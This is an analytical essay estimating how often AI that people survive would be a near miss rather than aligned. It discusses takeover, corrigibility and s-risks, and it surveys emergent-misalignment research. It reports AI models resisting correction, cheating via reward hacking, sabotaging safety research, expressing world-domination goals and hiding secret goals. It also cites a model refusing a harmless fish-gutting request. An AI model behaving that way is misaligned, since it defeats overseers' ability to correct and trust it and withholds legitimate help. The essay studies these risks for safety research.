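Suppose that human values have 20 essential aspects and that an AI gets each right with probability 0.9. One of them is that people should exist, and people survive if and only if the AI gets that one right. (These numbers and the others in this section's calculations are illustrative, except where they come from a named estimate.)

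If the errors are independent, the AI gets all 20 aspects right with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. People survive 90% of the time, but the AI is aligned in only 13.5% of the cases where they survive, and near misses are more than six times as common as full success. If instead a single mechanism determines all 20 aspects and works with probability 0.9, the AI gets everything right 90% of the time and nothing right otherwise, so there are no near misses and the AI is aligned whenever people survive.

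An AI is as likely to get any given value right in one case as in the other, so developers couldn't tell which case they were in by measuring how often AIs get each value right. They would need to know whether an AI that gets one value wrong is more likely to get others wrong too, and experiments on today's models provide some evidence about this. Someone who gives the single mechanism more than about a 42% chance should think that survivors probably have aligned AI.

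A more realistic mechanism would be imperfect. Suppose that when it works, it gets each aspect right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. When it fails, the AI always lacks some important part of human values, but people may survive anyway.

| Chance that the mechanism works | Chance that people survive if it fails | All 20 aspects right | Aligned AI, among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
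| 90% | 10% | 74% | 82% |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 43% |

When the mechanism is unlikely to work, the share of survivors who have aligned AI depends heavily on how often people survive its failure. If they survive one failure in a hundred, about three quarters of survivors have aligned AI, but if they survive one in ten, fewer than half do. The sceptic therefore needs both parts of the argument to hold, that one mechanism carries nearly all human values and that an AI rarely ends up protecting people in any other way.

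The pessimist's case depends on how many aspects are essential and on whether the errors are independent. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one aspect is essential. Suppose five of the 20 are, including people's existence, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. It then gets all five right 59% of the time, and about two thirds of survivors have aligned AI. If all 20 are essential, the AI would have to get each one right more than 96% of the time for most survivors to have aligned AI.

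A shared mechanism can also produce near misses. Suppose that training teaches an AI to value whatever people would approve of if they saw it, instead of what is good for them. The AI would want people to exist so that they could approve of things, but it would get truth, friendship and freedom slightly wrong, all in the same direction. This is a problem for the sceptic, because the mechanism has conveyed the concept of a person correctly and distorted everything else. The equivalent in the translation example is a stranger who knows Japanese but consistently makes every character nicer.

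Independence between AIs, unlike independence between values, might work in people's favour. If a thousand AIs shared power and each had values that were slightly wrong in a different way, their errors might partly cancel out. But developers who use similar methods will probably produce AIs with similar errors, and averaging doesn't restore a value that all of them lack. Carlsmith compares a universe full of paperclips with one that several AIs have divided between paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks, which is no better for people.

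### How narrow is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought argue that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value humanity could achieve. One of their models treats the value of the future as the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their example, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02.

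The paper also models a future's value as the product of five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the product is about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

Small errors in every factor also matter more if we multiply the factors than if we average them. If an AI gets each of 20 factors 95% right, the average is 95%, but the product is about 36%.

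Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live freely on a restored Earth or elsewhere, with little suffering among animals. They think even this future might lose most of the achievable value, perhaps without its inhabitants noticing that anything was wrong. The inhabitants could mistreat digital minds, or stay few in number when a far larger civilisation would have been much better. They could also be mistaken about whether only bliss matters or knowledge and friendship matter too, and so fill space with the wrong kinds of lives.

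This model doesn't give the ratio of near misses to full successes, because the essay asks how often humanity would reach a great future if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which continues the argument, makes a comparison with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design for flight. Carlsmith similarly points out that people can aim guns, even though guns can fire in any direction. A narrow target means that developers have to aim well, but how well they can aim is a separate question.

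Forethought's standard is also much higher than the one most people have in mind when they ask whether AI is aligned. A future falls short of "mostly great" if it is worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Many futures could fail this test and still be wonderful compared with the present. If we count all of them as near misses, near misses will be very common, but a pessimist who relies on this can't then assume that the typical survivor is miserable.

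### Would a near miss let people correct it?

So far we have treated the AI's errors as permanent. If people could find and fix them, many near misses would become aligned AI. In our second earlier forecast, where alignment had a prior of 0.02 and a near miss 0.08, the AI was misaligned in 80% of the cases where people survived. If people corrected half the near misses, this would fall to 40%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The AI could leave every attribute that its objective doesn't mention unchanged. Doing better on its objective would then make people better off, but it's hard to make an AI protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people could keep changing the objective. If they have 8 units of goods and an air quality of only 2, they can tell the AI to improve only the air. Utility rises from 1.75 to 1.94 as the AI moves to 5 units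 of goods and an air quality of 5. They then have to stop it, because improving the air further would sacrifice too many goods.

They prove that people can always improve their situation by repeatedly choosing the attributes that matter most at the time, until all the attributes matter equally. The proof requires that the AI not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and that people remain able to change the objective. If the AI might be wasteful, no option has a better worst case than switching it off immediately.

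Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Optimists about correction hope that an AI with nearly the right values would be corrigible, because it would want people to fix the remaining errors in its objective. They compare alignment to a basin of attraction. Just as a ball placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, an AI that starts close enough to alignment would get closer.

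People's ability to correct an AI could almost reverse the calculation for independent errors. Suppose that one of the 20 aspects is respect for people's right to correct the AI, and that people can repair all the other errors if the AI gets this one right. Then 90% of survivors end up with aligned AI, instead of 13.5%. The result depends mainly on how likely developers are to get that aspect right, and much less on the number of aspects.

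Critics think the bowl is the wrong picture. An AI might cooperate in every situation that resembles its training without anything that keeps it cooperative elsewhere. When it becomes more capable, it may think harder about its goals and discover that they differ from its developers' goals, which would give it a reason to resist the developers. So developers could fix every problem that appears in training and still know little about how a more capable AI will behave. One commenter who had been somewhat optimistic about such a basin came to agree that there isn't much of one, but still thought that an AI of roughly human ability could help developers predict how it or its successor might go wrong, as long as it believed itself to be aligned.

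Value fragility makes the optimists' position harder to defend. As Carlsmith explains, if a slightly misaligned AI would create a future that people find almost worthless, by the same reasoning the AI might find a human-run future almost worthless. Correcting the AI would replace its values with slightly different ones, so the AI would expect a bad outcome by its own standards. It's therefore difficult to believe both that tiny errors ruin the future and that an AI with tiny errors will gladly let people fix them. The AI might still accept correction if it valued deference for its own sake or had goals that don't lead to extreme optimisation.

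Its reluctance would also matter more in some situations than in others. If taking over is risky, an AI that expects to be fairly satisfied with a human-run world may prefer not to try. Carlsmith notes that if taking over is very easy, an AI might do it to get the last 1% of what it wants, even if people would give it the other 99%.

Alignment might even tend to decay. In a post on Redwood Research's blog, Alek Westover, Anshul Khandelwal and their coauthors describe an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", the idea that an aligned AI generally becomes misaligned after enough successive changes. They compare such an AI to a warm pot that cools unless somebody keeps heating it. In the stronger version of the hypothesis, this happens even if developers keep only the changes that look good on fixed, unreliable tests. If so, an AI that starts out aligned could become a near miss and later a wide miss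 while its test results stayed the same.

People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it. In Yudkowsky's world of false discoveries, everyone feels that they are making discoveries. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer their own preferences so that they are satisfied with mediocre lives. The near misses that remain uncorrected would disproportionately be ones that resist people or have flaws people can't see.

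### Survivors of a wide miss

An AI can also keep people alive without having learned anything close to human values. In Greenblatt's estimate, most survivors live because the AI cares about people slightly or because of trade. An AI with only such a motive might spend a billionth of its resources on humanity and the rest on goals that no human shares, so it is best to count it as a wide miss, even though people survive. By contrast, the pessimist was picturing an AI that devotes all its resources to a distorted version of what people want.

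The sceptic's argument about the concept of a person doesn't rule out survival through trade. If distant aliens would trade for living humans, an AI would need to know what humans are in order to supply them, and any AI clever enough to take over would know that. It wouldn't need the concept in its own goals, as an AI that cared slightly about people would. Many people could therefore live under misaligned AI even if there were almost no near misses.

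In the next table, we apply Greenblatt's figure to our two earlier forecasts. We assume that every misaligned AI takes over, and that people survive all near misses and 75% of wide misses.

| AI that survivors live under | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 25% | 3% |
| Near miss | 6% | 10% |
| Wide miss | 69% | 87% |

On these assumptions, survivors probably do have misaligned AI, as the pessimist claims, but it is more likely a wide miss than a near miss. In the second forecast, near misses are four times as likely as alignment, but only a tenth of survivors live under a near miss. The pessimist can conclude that the typical survivor lives under a near miss only if near misses are common and people rarely survive wide misses.

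Some AIs are hard to classify as near or wide misses. One might have absorbed enough ordinary morality to refuse to kill anyone, but not care whether people have children, so humanity slowly dies out. Another might get 99% of what it wants from a small share of its resources and use all the other galaxies for the last 1%, a possibility that Carlsmith raises in a different context. If that small share goes to a human society that the AI cares about in a distorted way, the AI might look like a near miss to the people living there, even though it uses most of its resources for something else.

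People living under such an AI would care more about how it treated them than about what it did with distant galaxies. An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness would have a reason to interfere in everything they did, while an AI that kept people alive for a buyer would have little reason to interfere beyond what the buyer asked for.

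## What do failures in today's AI models show about near misses?

Nobody has yet examined an AI powerful enough to take over, but researchers have made many present-day language models misbehave. These failures are some evidence about how often an AI that goes wrong ends up close to human values, and about whether an AI that gets one value wrong tends to get others wrong too. The sceptic's case depends on the answer to the second question.

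A failed model might be indifferent to human values, hold a distorted version of them, or invert them by pursuing what people want to avoid. Suppose a user needs money quickly and asks for ideas. An indifferent model might answer with whatever text its training rewarded. A model with distorted values might praise the user's hopeless business plan, because people like praise. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI gave this request to a model they had trained on incorrect car maintenance advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, which looks more like inversion.

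Indifference would be a wide miss, distortion would be a near miss, and inversion could be either. An AI that wants people to suffer has to keep them alive, so we can call it a near miss. An AI that wants humanity dead leaves no survivors, so we count it as a wide miss here, even though its goals are about people.

### The 2019 sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People read four possible continuations and picked the happiest. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how much people would like a piece of text. They then trained the language model to write text that scored well. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's style kept the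 text coherent.

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people disliked. Ziegler and colleagues say this would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English as it was trained towards negative sentiment. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop production.

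The model had inverted a rating scheme rather than human values as a whole, so it wrote what these labellers would have rated lowest, which is far from the worst thing a model could do. But it could find that text so reliably only because the reward model predicted fairly well what people liked. That is why some people worry about the same mistake in a far more powerful AI.

A model's preferences can invert without a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a modern reward model (training it further on a small dataset) with 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in that area and seven others. The inversion was more complete than in the underlying language model after the same training. Developers use reward models to train other models, so an inverted one could do a lot of damage.

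### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenAI language model GPT-4o on a dataset that Wang and colleagues describe as 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for the eradication of humanity.

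Most of the model's answers were still ordinary. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study, puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on the questions in the original paper's first chart and 5.7% on another measure.

The controls suggest that the effect depends on what the training data implies about the model's role. Wang and colleagues found no such effect after training on correct code or correct advice. Training on insecure code also does no broad harm if the user in the training examples asked for it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that writing insecure code on request is evidence of following instructions, while writing it unprompted is evidence of malice. The paper compares this to the difference between praising a child for playing a bully in a school play and praising the child for actual bullying.

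Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with incorrect advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning sometimes included the phrase "bad boy persona".

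In November 2025, Anthropic reported that misalignment could also arise from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the post by Marks and colleagues, recounts that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed that desire. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Owain Evans said the sabotage occurred when researchers had the model help with safety research in a real codebase.

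This kind of cheating closely resembles the sceptic's proxy failure, since the model pursues a passing grade instead of working software. The sceptic expected such an AI to become indifferent to people, but Claude became hostile in a way familiar from films. Wang and colleagues ran their own reward hacking experiment and found no broad misalignment, but deception and sabotage of oversight did increase. It's unclear which result is more typical, and neither shows what would happen after much longer training.

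### Do the errors come together?

In emergent misalignment, teaching a model bad car maintenance also affects its views on robbery. This is evidence that a model's errors about different values are shared, since independent errors wouldn't spread from one subject to another. In *The Evil Vector*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the result as though fine-tuning had found a single "good versus evil" direction inside the model. He reports that Yudkowsky, who still expected everyone to die, called it "possibly" the best alignment news of the year.

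Corrections seem to spread too. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and then trained it on 120 secure ones, which almost entirely removed the misalignment. Training it instead on 120 correct answers about health left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned. A developer who could move all of a model's values in the right direction at once wouldn't have to get each of them right separately.

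But several later studies suggest that the errors are less closely linked than this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before fine-tuning, how closely a model's internal response to a question resembled its response to the fine-tuning data. These measurements predicted which questions would later get evil answers. The correlation between a question's distance from the fine-tuning data and how evil its answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closest questions always got the most evil answers. Putting the same training content in another format, such as medical advice written as computer code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half.

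They also found no single direction for misalignment that worked across all their models. In one test, they removed the direction associated with insecure code from a model that had learned bad medical advice, and the model became more misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

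These differences matter for survival. Suppose two models both give misaligned answers 20% of the time, but one's answers favour ruling people and the other's favour eradicating them. A powerful AI with the goal of ruling people might leave a large population alive, while one with the goal of eradicating them would leave nobody. Shared errors help the sceptic only if they include an error about the value of people existing.

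The evidence for easy correction is also weaker than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned a 14-billion-parameter model with risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to fix it, and later bad advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again.

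Emergent misalignment itself has held up better. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a version in which small models are misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier attempts. The effect appeared in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. However, one commenter thought the results looked more like a failure to replicate the original finding. Some apparent misalignment may also be a model repeating its training material in the wrong place. The blog post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model that answers "What is your wish?" with risky financial advice, which looks more like overfitting than a change of values.

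### Characters from human writing

One explanation for these results is that language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and developers then train them to play a helpful assistant. If the training data shows the assistant behaving badly, the model switches to a character who would behave that way.

Wang and colleagues found some of these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models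 behave better. Several others related to sarcasm, which may explain why some of the bad answers read like parody.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers can find the relevant patterns in a model before it becomes misaligned. Fine-tuning may therefore mostly strengthen a character the model has already learned.

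A prompt can even bring out such a character without any change to the model. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of bad advice in a model's prompt. About a third of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's own answers, compared with about 1% when it appeared as documents.

If powerful AIs fail in this way, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Wide misses would then be a smaller share of failures than if training produced arbitrary goals, because a megalomaniac AI would want people to rule over, and even a resentful one would care what people had done to it.

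A familiar character can still have inhuman goals, though. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about hiding its secret goal, and Claude completed it with "making paperclips". They think Claude got this from stories about AI, since nothing in its later training would plausibly have encouraged it. Human writing includes paperclip maximisers as well as tyrants, so a model that imitates its characters could imitate one whose goals are a wide miss.

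Ordinary models also show distorted values. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this unethical. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a later Llama model that drifted out of its assistant role while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Llama 2 applied a concern about harm where it didn't belong. The later model may have sympathised too much with the user, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether that was the cause.

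### Would the same failures appear in a more capable AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement treats emergent misalignment as minor good news, mainly because it may make weak AIs more useful, but gives two reasons to doubt that it helps with superintelligence. First, the direction inside a model that looks like goodness probably isn't quite goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. Second, even if a model had the right concept, that concept might not control what the model does. The supplement distinguishes the masks a model wears from the machinery that selects them, and argues that the machinery's drives are what matter.

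These characters come and go easily, which supports this objection. If eight examples in a prompt can bring one out, it's unlikely to reflect a settled goal. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, another post, suggests that the bad role competes with the ordinary one each time the model writes an answer, which would explain why only some answers are misaligned. The good behaviour may be no more settled. Qureshi, summarising the interview with Evans, warns that a model can pass standard safety tests and still misbehave in response to a trigger that nobody thought to test.

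Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the characters a model plays explain its behaviour. They contrast a model that merely simulates the assistant with one that has alien goals and plays the assistant to pursue them. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it has in chess and Go. They therefore think more of this training could make models less like human characters, although they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when such training increased substantially.

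The character-based account fits many of the experiments, but most of them involve light fine-tuning of a model that developers have already trained as an assistant. An AI capable of taking over might have had far more training that rewarded results. This difference is a serious problem for using today's failures to estimate the ratio of near misses to wide misses.

The design of the experiments also makes them more likely to find inverted values than indifferent ones. Researchers usually train a model on harmful data and then count the coherent answers that a judge considers harmful. If the model's values had collapsed into noise, they would discard its answers as incoherent. If it had alien goals but found it useful to answer politely, it would pass the test. Researchers would not record either case as a wide miss, however common such models were.

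### What the experiments leave out

No present model has had the power to decide whether people survive, so a chatbot's call for human eradication is weak evidence of how often people would survive a misaligned AI that did. The experiments help estimate *s* mainly by giving evidence about the mix of near and wide misses, because *s* is the average of the chances of surviving each, weighted by that mix.

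Suppose the prior for alignment is 0.2 and we conclude from experiments that half of all misaligned AIs are near misses, instead of one in sixteen. The table shows the probability of misalignment given survival under two illustrative assumptions about who survives.

| Near misses among misaligned AIs | People survive every near miss and no wide miss | People survive 75% of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 20% | 75% |
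| 1 in 2 | 67% | 75% |

In the middle column, the new evidence reverses the conclusion about whether survivors probably have aligned AI. In the last column, it leaves that conclusion unchanged but makes a misaligned AI that people survive much more likely to be a near miss. To choose between the columns, we would need to know what an AI with real power would do with people it had no strong reason to keep, and we can't learn that by fine-tuning a chatbot.

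## Could near misses matter most even if they are rare?

If near misses are terrible enough, someone could be fairly sure that survivors would have aligned AI and still expect survival to turn out badly on average. To see when this happens, we can give extinction a value of 0, a future with aligned AI a value of +1, and a near miss a value of −*L*. A near miss is then *L* times as far below extinction in value as aligned AI is above it.

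### How bad does a near miss have to be?

Suppose that near misses make up 5% of the worlds where people survive, and that the AI in all the others is aligned. The average value of a surviving world is 0.95 − 0.05*L*, which falls below zero when *L* is greater than 19. If *f* is the share of near misses, they outweigh the good when

*L* > (1 − *f*) / *f*

The right-hand side is the odds that survivors have aligned AI, which are 19 to 1 in this example.

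| Near misses among surviving worlds | *L* above which they outweigh the good |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The rows for 20% and 80% match our two earlier forecasts, in which people survive every near miss and no wide miss. The first forecaster should prefer extinction to the average surviving world only if a near miss is more than four times as bad as alignment is good, while the second should prefer extinction if a near miss is more than a quarter as bad as alignment is good.

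However, if near misses make up 5% of surviving worlds and *L* is 20, the average surviving world is slightly worse than extinction even though 19 in 20 are good.

Near misses could also "matter most" by accounting for more of the expected loss than extinction does. Compared with alignment, extinction loses 1 unit of value and a near miss loses 1 + *L*, so near misses account for more of the loss when *n*(1 + *L*) is greater than *w*. This requires an *L* above 14 in the first forecast and above about 10 in the second. If *L* is 1, the second forecaster should think both that survival is bad on average and that most of the expected loss comes from extinction.

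### Where the "deep pit" came from

The pessimist who mentioned a "deep pit around the peak" in the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* linked to an earlier discussion. The phrase seems to come from the comments on *S-risks*, a June 2017 post. A commenter there pictured all the superintelligences people might build as a landscape, with height representing value. AIs that simply kill everyone form a big flat plain. Aligned AI is a tall, sharp peak, and the designs around it form a pit that is "astronomically deeper". The commenter thought the pit should be compared with the peak and wrote that "If the pit is more likely, I'd rather have the plain."

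*L* is how bad a near miss would be relative to how good an aligned outcome would be. The 2021 exchange was mostly about how likely near misses are, but the 2017 argument relied mostly on how bad they would be. The same commenter thought that an outcome with astronomical suffering could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. If so, near misses could outweigh aligned outcomes even if they are less likely. With *L* at a million, about one near miss in every million surviving worlds would be enough to make extinction preferable.

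Another participant didn't believe the figure of a million, and guessed that such outcomes were about 100 times less likely than extinction. If so, they would have to be 100 times as bad as extinction to do as much expected harm. The participant also thought most of the scenarios discussed were unlikely to lead to *optimised* suffering, meaning suffering that an AI produces as efficiently as it can.

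### Tomasik's two cases

Brian Tomasik describes two near misses on the website Reducing Suffering that differ mainly in whether the suffering is optimised. In the first, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect formula for human values, *V*, and people tell it to maximise *V*. A cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory, so it maximises −*V* instead. This is by definition the worst thing the AI could do by human standards, and it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

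In SignFlip, the outcome is worse if people succeed in describing their values. If animal advocates had persuaded everyone that insects matter, the AI would torment ants and cockroaches too. A paperclip maximiser has no formula that could go wrong in this way.

Tomasik hopes this case is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and several teams could specify the values independently to catch one another's mistakes. He is slightly more worried about human slips. In 2016 a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer described a hacker's email as "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate", which helped the hackers get into the campaign chairman's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. The flipped reward at OpenAI in 2019 is a closer parallel, although that model could do nothing worse than write obscene text.

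The second case, MisconfiguredMinds, is our earlier example of an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures and makes mentally ill ones instead. Tomasik expects a vastly lower density of suffering than in SignFlip, because nothing is optimising for suffering.

Moral progress could make this future worse too. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's has about 3 billion, so by this crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a human would judge a universe of misconfigured cows to contain more suffering than one of misconfigured people.

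Because the two cases differ so much, a single value of *L* has to be an average over near misses, and a few extreme ones can dominate it. Suppose *L* is 2 for almost every near miss but a million for one in a thousand. The average is then about 1,000, far above the threshold of 19, but it would be only 2 without the extreme cases. If near misses are 5% of surviving worlds, the conclusion depends on one surviving world in 20,000.

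### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether opposing suffering could do more harm than good. Let 1 be the most suffering that could exist in the part of the universe we can reach. He supposes that the future will contain, on average, a millionth of that by default. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most this millionth, but if its sign flips, it creates the full amount. If a flip has probability *p*, then expected suffering is *p* even if the AI abolishes all suffering whenever its sign doesn't flip, compared with a millionth without this goal. So the goal does net harm if *p* is greater than one in a million.

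This happens because suffering starts out close to its minimum, so it can rise far more than it can fall. Someone who wants more of something rare, such as happiness or paperclips, has much more to gain than to lose. A paperclip maximiser whose goal was flipped would destroy only the few paperclips that would otherwise have existed.

Tomasik calls the calculation "simplistic", and it depends on several strong assumptions. One is that the flipped AI reaches the maximum. If it reached only 1% of the maximum, the break-even probability would rise to one in 10,000.

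Another assumption is the default of a millionth of the maximum, which leaves hardly any room for other routes to extreme suffering. A one-in-100,000 chance that sadists or warring AIs would bring about the maximum would alone make the default ten times higher. An AI that opposed suffering might prevent some of these disasters, so its benefits would be larger too.

The calculation also assumes that a flip would be dangerous only if people cared about suffering. But an AI with ordinary human values already dislikes suffering, so flipping the sign of its values would be horrific even if nobody had campaigned for more concern. Only the extra suffering that the campaign would add to a flip should count against it. The calculation also ignores happiness, which most people wouldn't.

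Tomasik has no overall opinion on whether concern for suffering is harmful. He suspects it does good, at least among people who can research such questions, and he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

No moral theory seems safe in both of his cases, either. Classical utilitarianism counts happiness and suffering, and negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, but he thinks a sign flip would be equally bad with either because both have the same worst outcome. A theory that counted only happiness would be safe in SignFlip, because the flipped AI would just prevent happiness. But in MisconfiguredMinds, the danger comes from creating minds, and that theory would lead the AI to fill the universe with happy ones. Negative utilitarianism is safest there, because it gives the AI no reason to create the minds.

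### Suffering without a near miss

The values used so far, exactly 0 for extinction and exactly +1 for alignment, are both doubtful. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) points out that outcomes in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity might differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) explains how an AI with no interest in human values could create an s-risk, defined as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The AI might build huge numbers of worker robots or software agents. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and the AI might give its workers pain if that is the simplest way to guide them. On one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses such as escape, while positive ones lead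 individuals to play, learn and build up resources of their own. An AI that wanted to stay in control might therefore want workers with only negative emotions.

The AI might also simulate conscious people to study their psychology, or create suffering minds to extort a rival that cares about them. How much suffering this would involve depends partly on what kinds of systems can suffer, which is an unsolved problem. An indifferent AI could create vast numbers of sufferers without trying if very simple programs can suffer, but there may be far fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

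People who keep control of their AI could cause astronomical suffering too. They might tell it to care only about humans and not protect other minds. They might have it give every living person a galaxy with no rules, and some owners would be cruel. Sotala and Gloor also imagine online games with conscious computer-controlled opponents. A player today can kill thousands of opponents in one game, so these minds could easily outnumber the players.

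Sotala and Gloor call a near miss a "flawed realization", a term from Nick Bostrom. An AI that learned values from human history might give some of them far too much weight. In Victorian London, for example, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried that it would cause lascivious dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor say that small changes to a recipe for utopia may produce much more suffering than an AI with completely different goals would. They describe ways this could happen but don't estimate how often it would.

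Tomasik gives reasons to doubt that a near miss would usually cause more suffering than other outcomes. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the very worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate these things whenever it was useful. In many near misses, the AI might also misunderstand what consciousness is, and so create far fewer conscious minds than an aligned AI would. These outcomes might then contain less suffering than successful alignment, particularly if the people who achieve it have some cruel impulses. But he thinks cases like SignFlip could be so devastating that they make near misses the most dangerous outcome even at a very low probability. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

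Suppose a world where AI has wiped out humanity is worth −1 instead of 0, because it contains suffering workers and simulations. If near misses make up 5% of surviving worlds, *L* now has to exceed 39, rather than 19, before the average surviving world is worse than extinction. If extinction is still worth 0 but suffering in aligned worlds halves their value to 0.5, the threshold drops to 9.5.

Estimates of the probability of s-risks also differ. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These claims are compatible if most s-risks are milder than the worst ones. The guide also says that aligning AI with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. Neither work gives a separate probability for near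 misses, so their figures for s-risks as a whole are not estimates of *n*.

### How moral views set *L*

*L* is a ratio, so it can be large because a near miss is very bad or because an aligned future isn't worth much. Sotala and Gloor describe moral intuitions that support each possibility. Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them, *L* has no upper limit when a near miss involves torture, and any share of such worlds is too large. Others, including Epicureans and many Buddhists, see happiness as the absence of suffering. On this view, a universe full of happy people is no better than an empty one, so the +1 for an aligned future shrinks to almost nothing and even a mildly miserable near miss outweighs it.

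A less extreme intuition is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Someone with this intuition would still value an aligned AI for saving the people alive today, but wouldn't value it much more for filling galaxies with new happy people.

For a classical utilitarian, suffering is as bad as equally intense happiness is good. If a near miss contains as many minds as an aligned future, and their suffering is as intense as the happiness would have been, *L* is 1. Near misses then outweigh the good only if they are a majority of surviving worlds. An s-risk can even be good overall on this view. If one life in a thousand is miserable and the rest are happy, a large enough civilisation contains astronomical suffering but is still very good.

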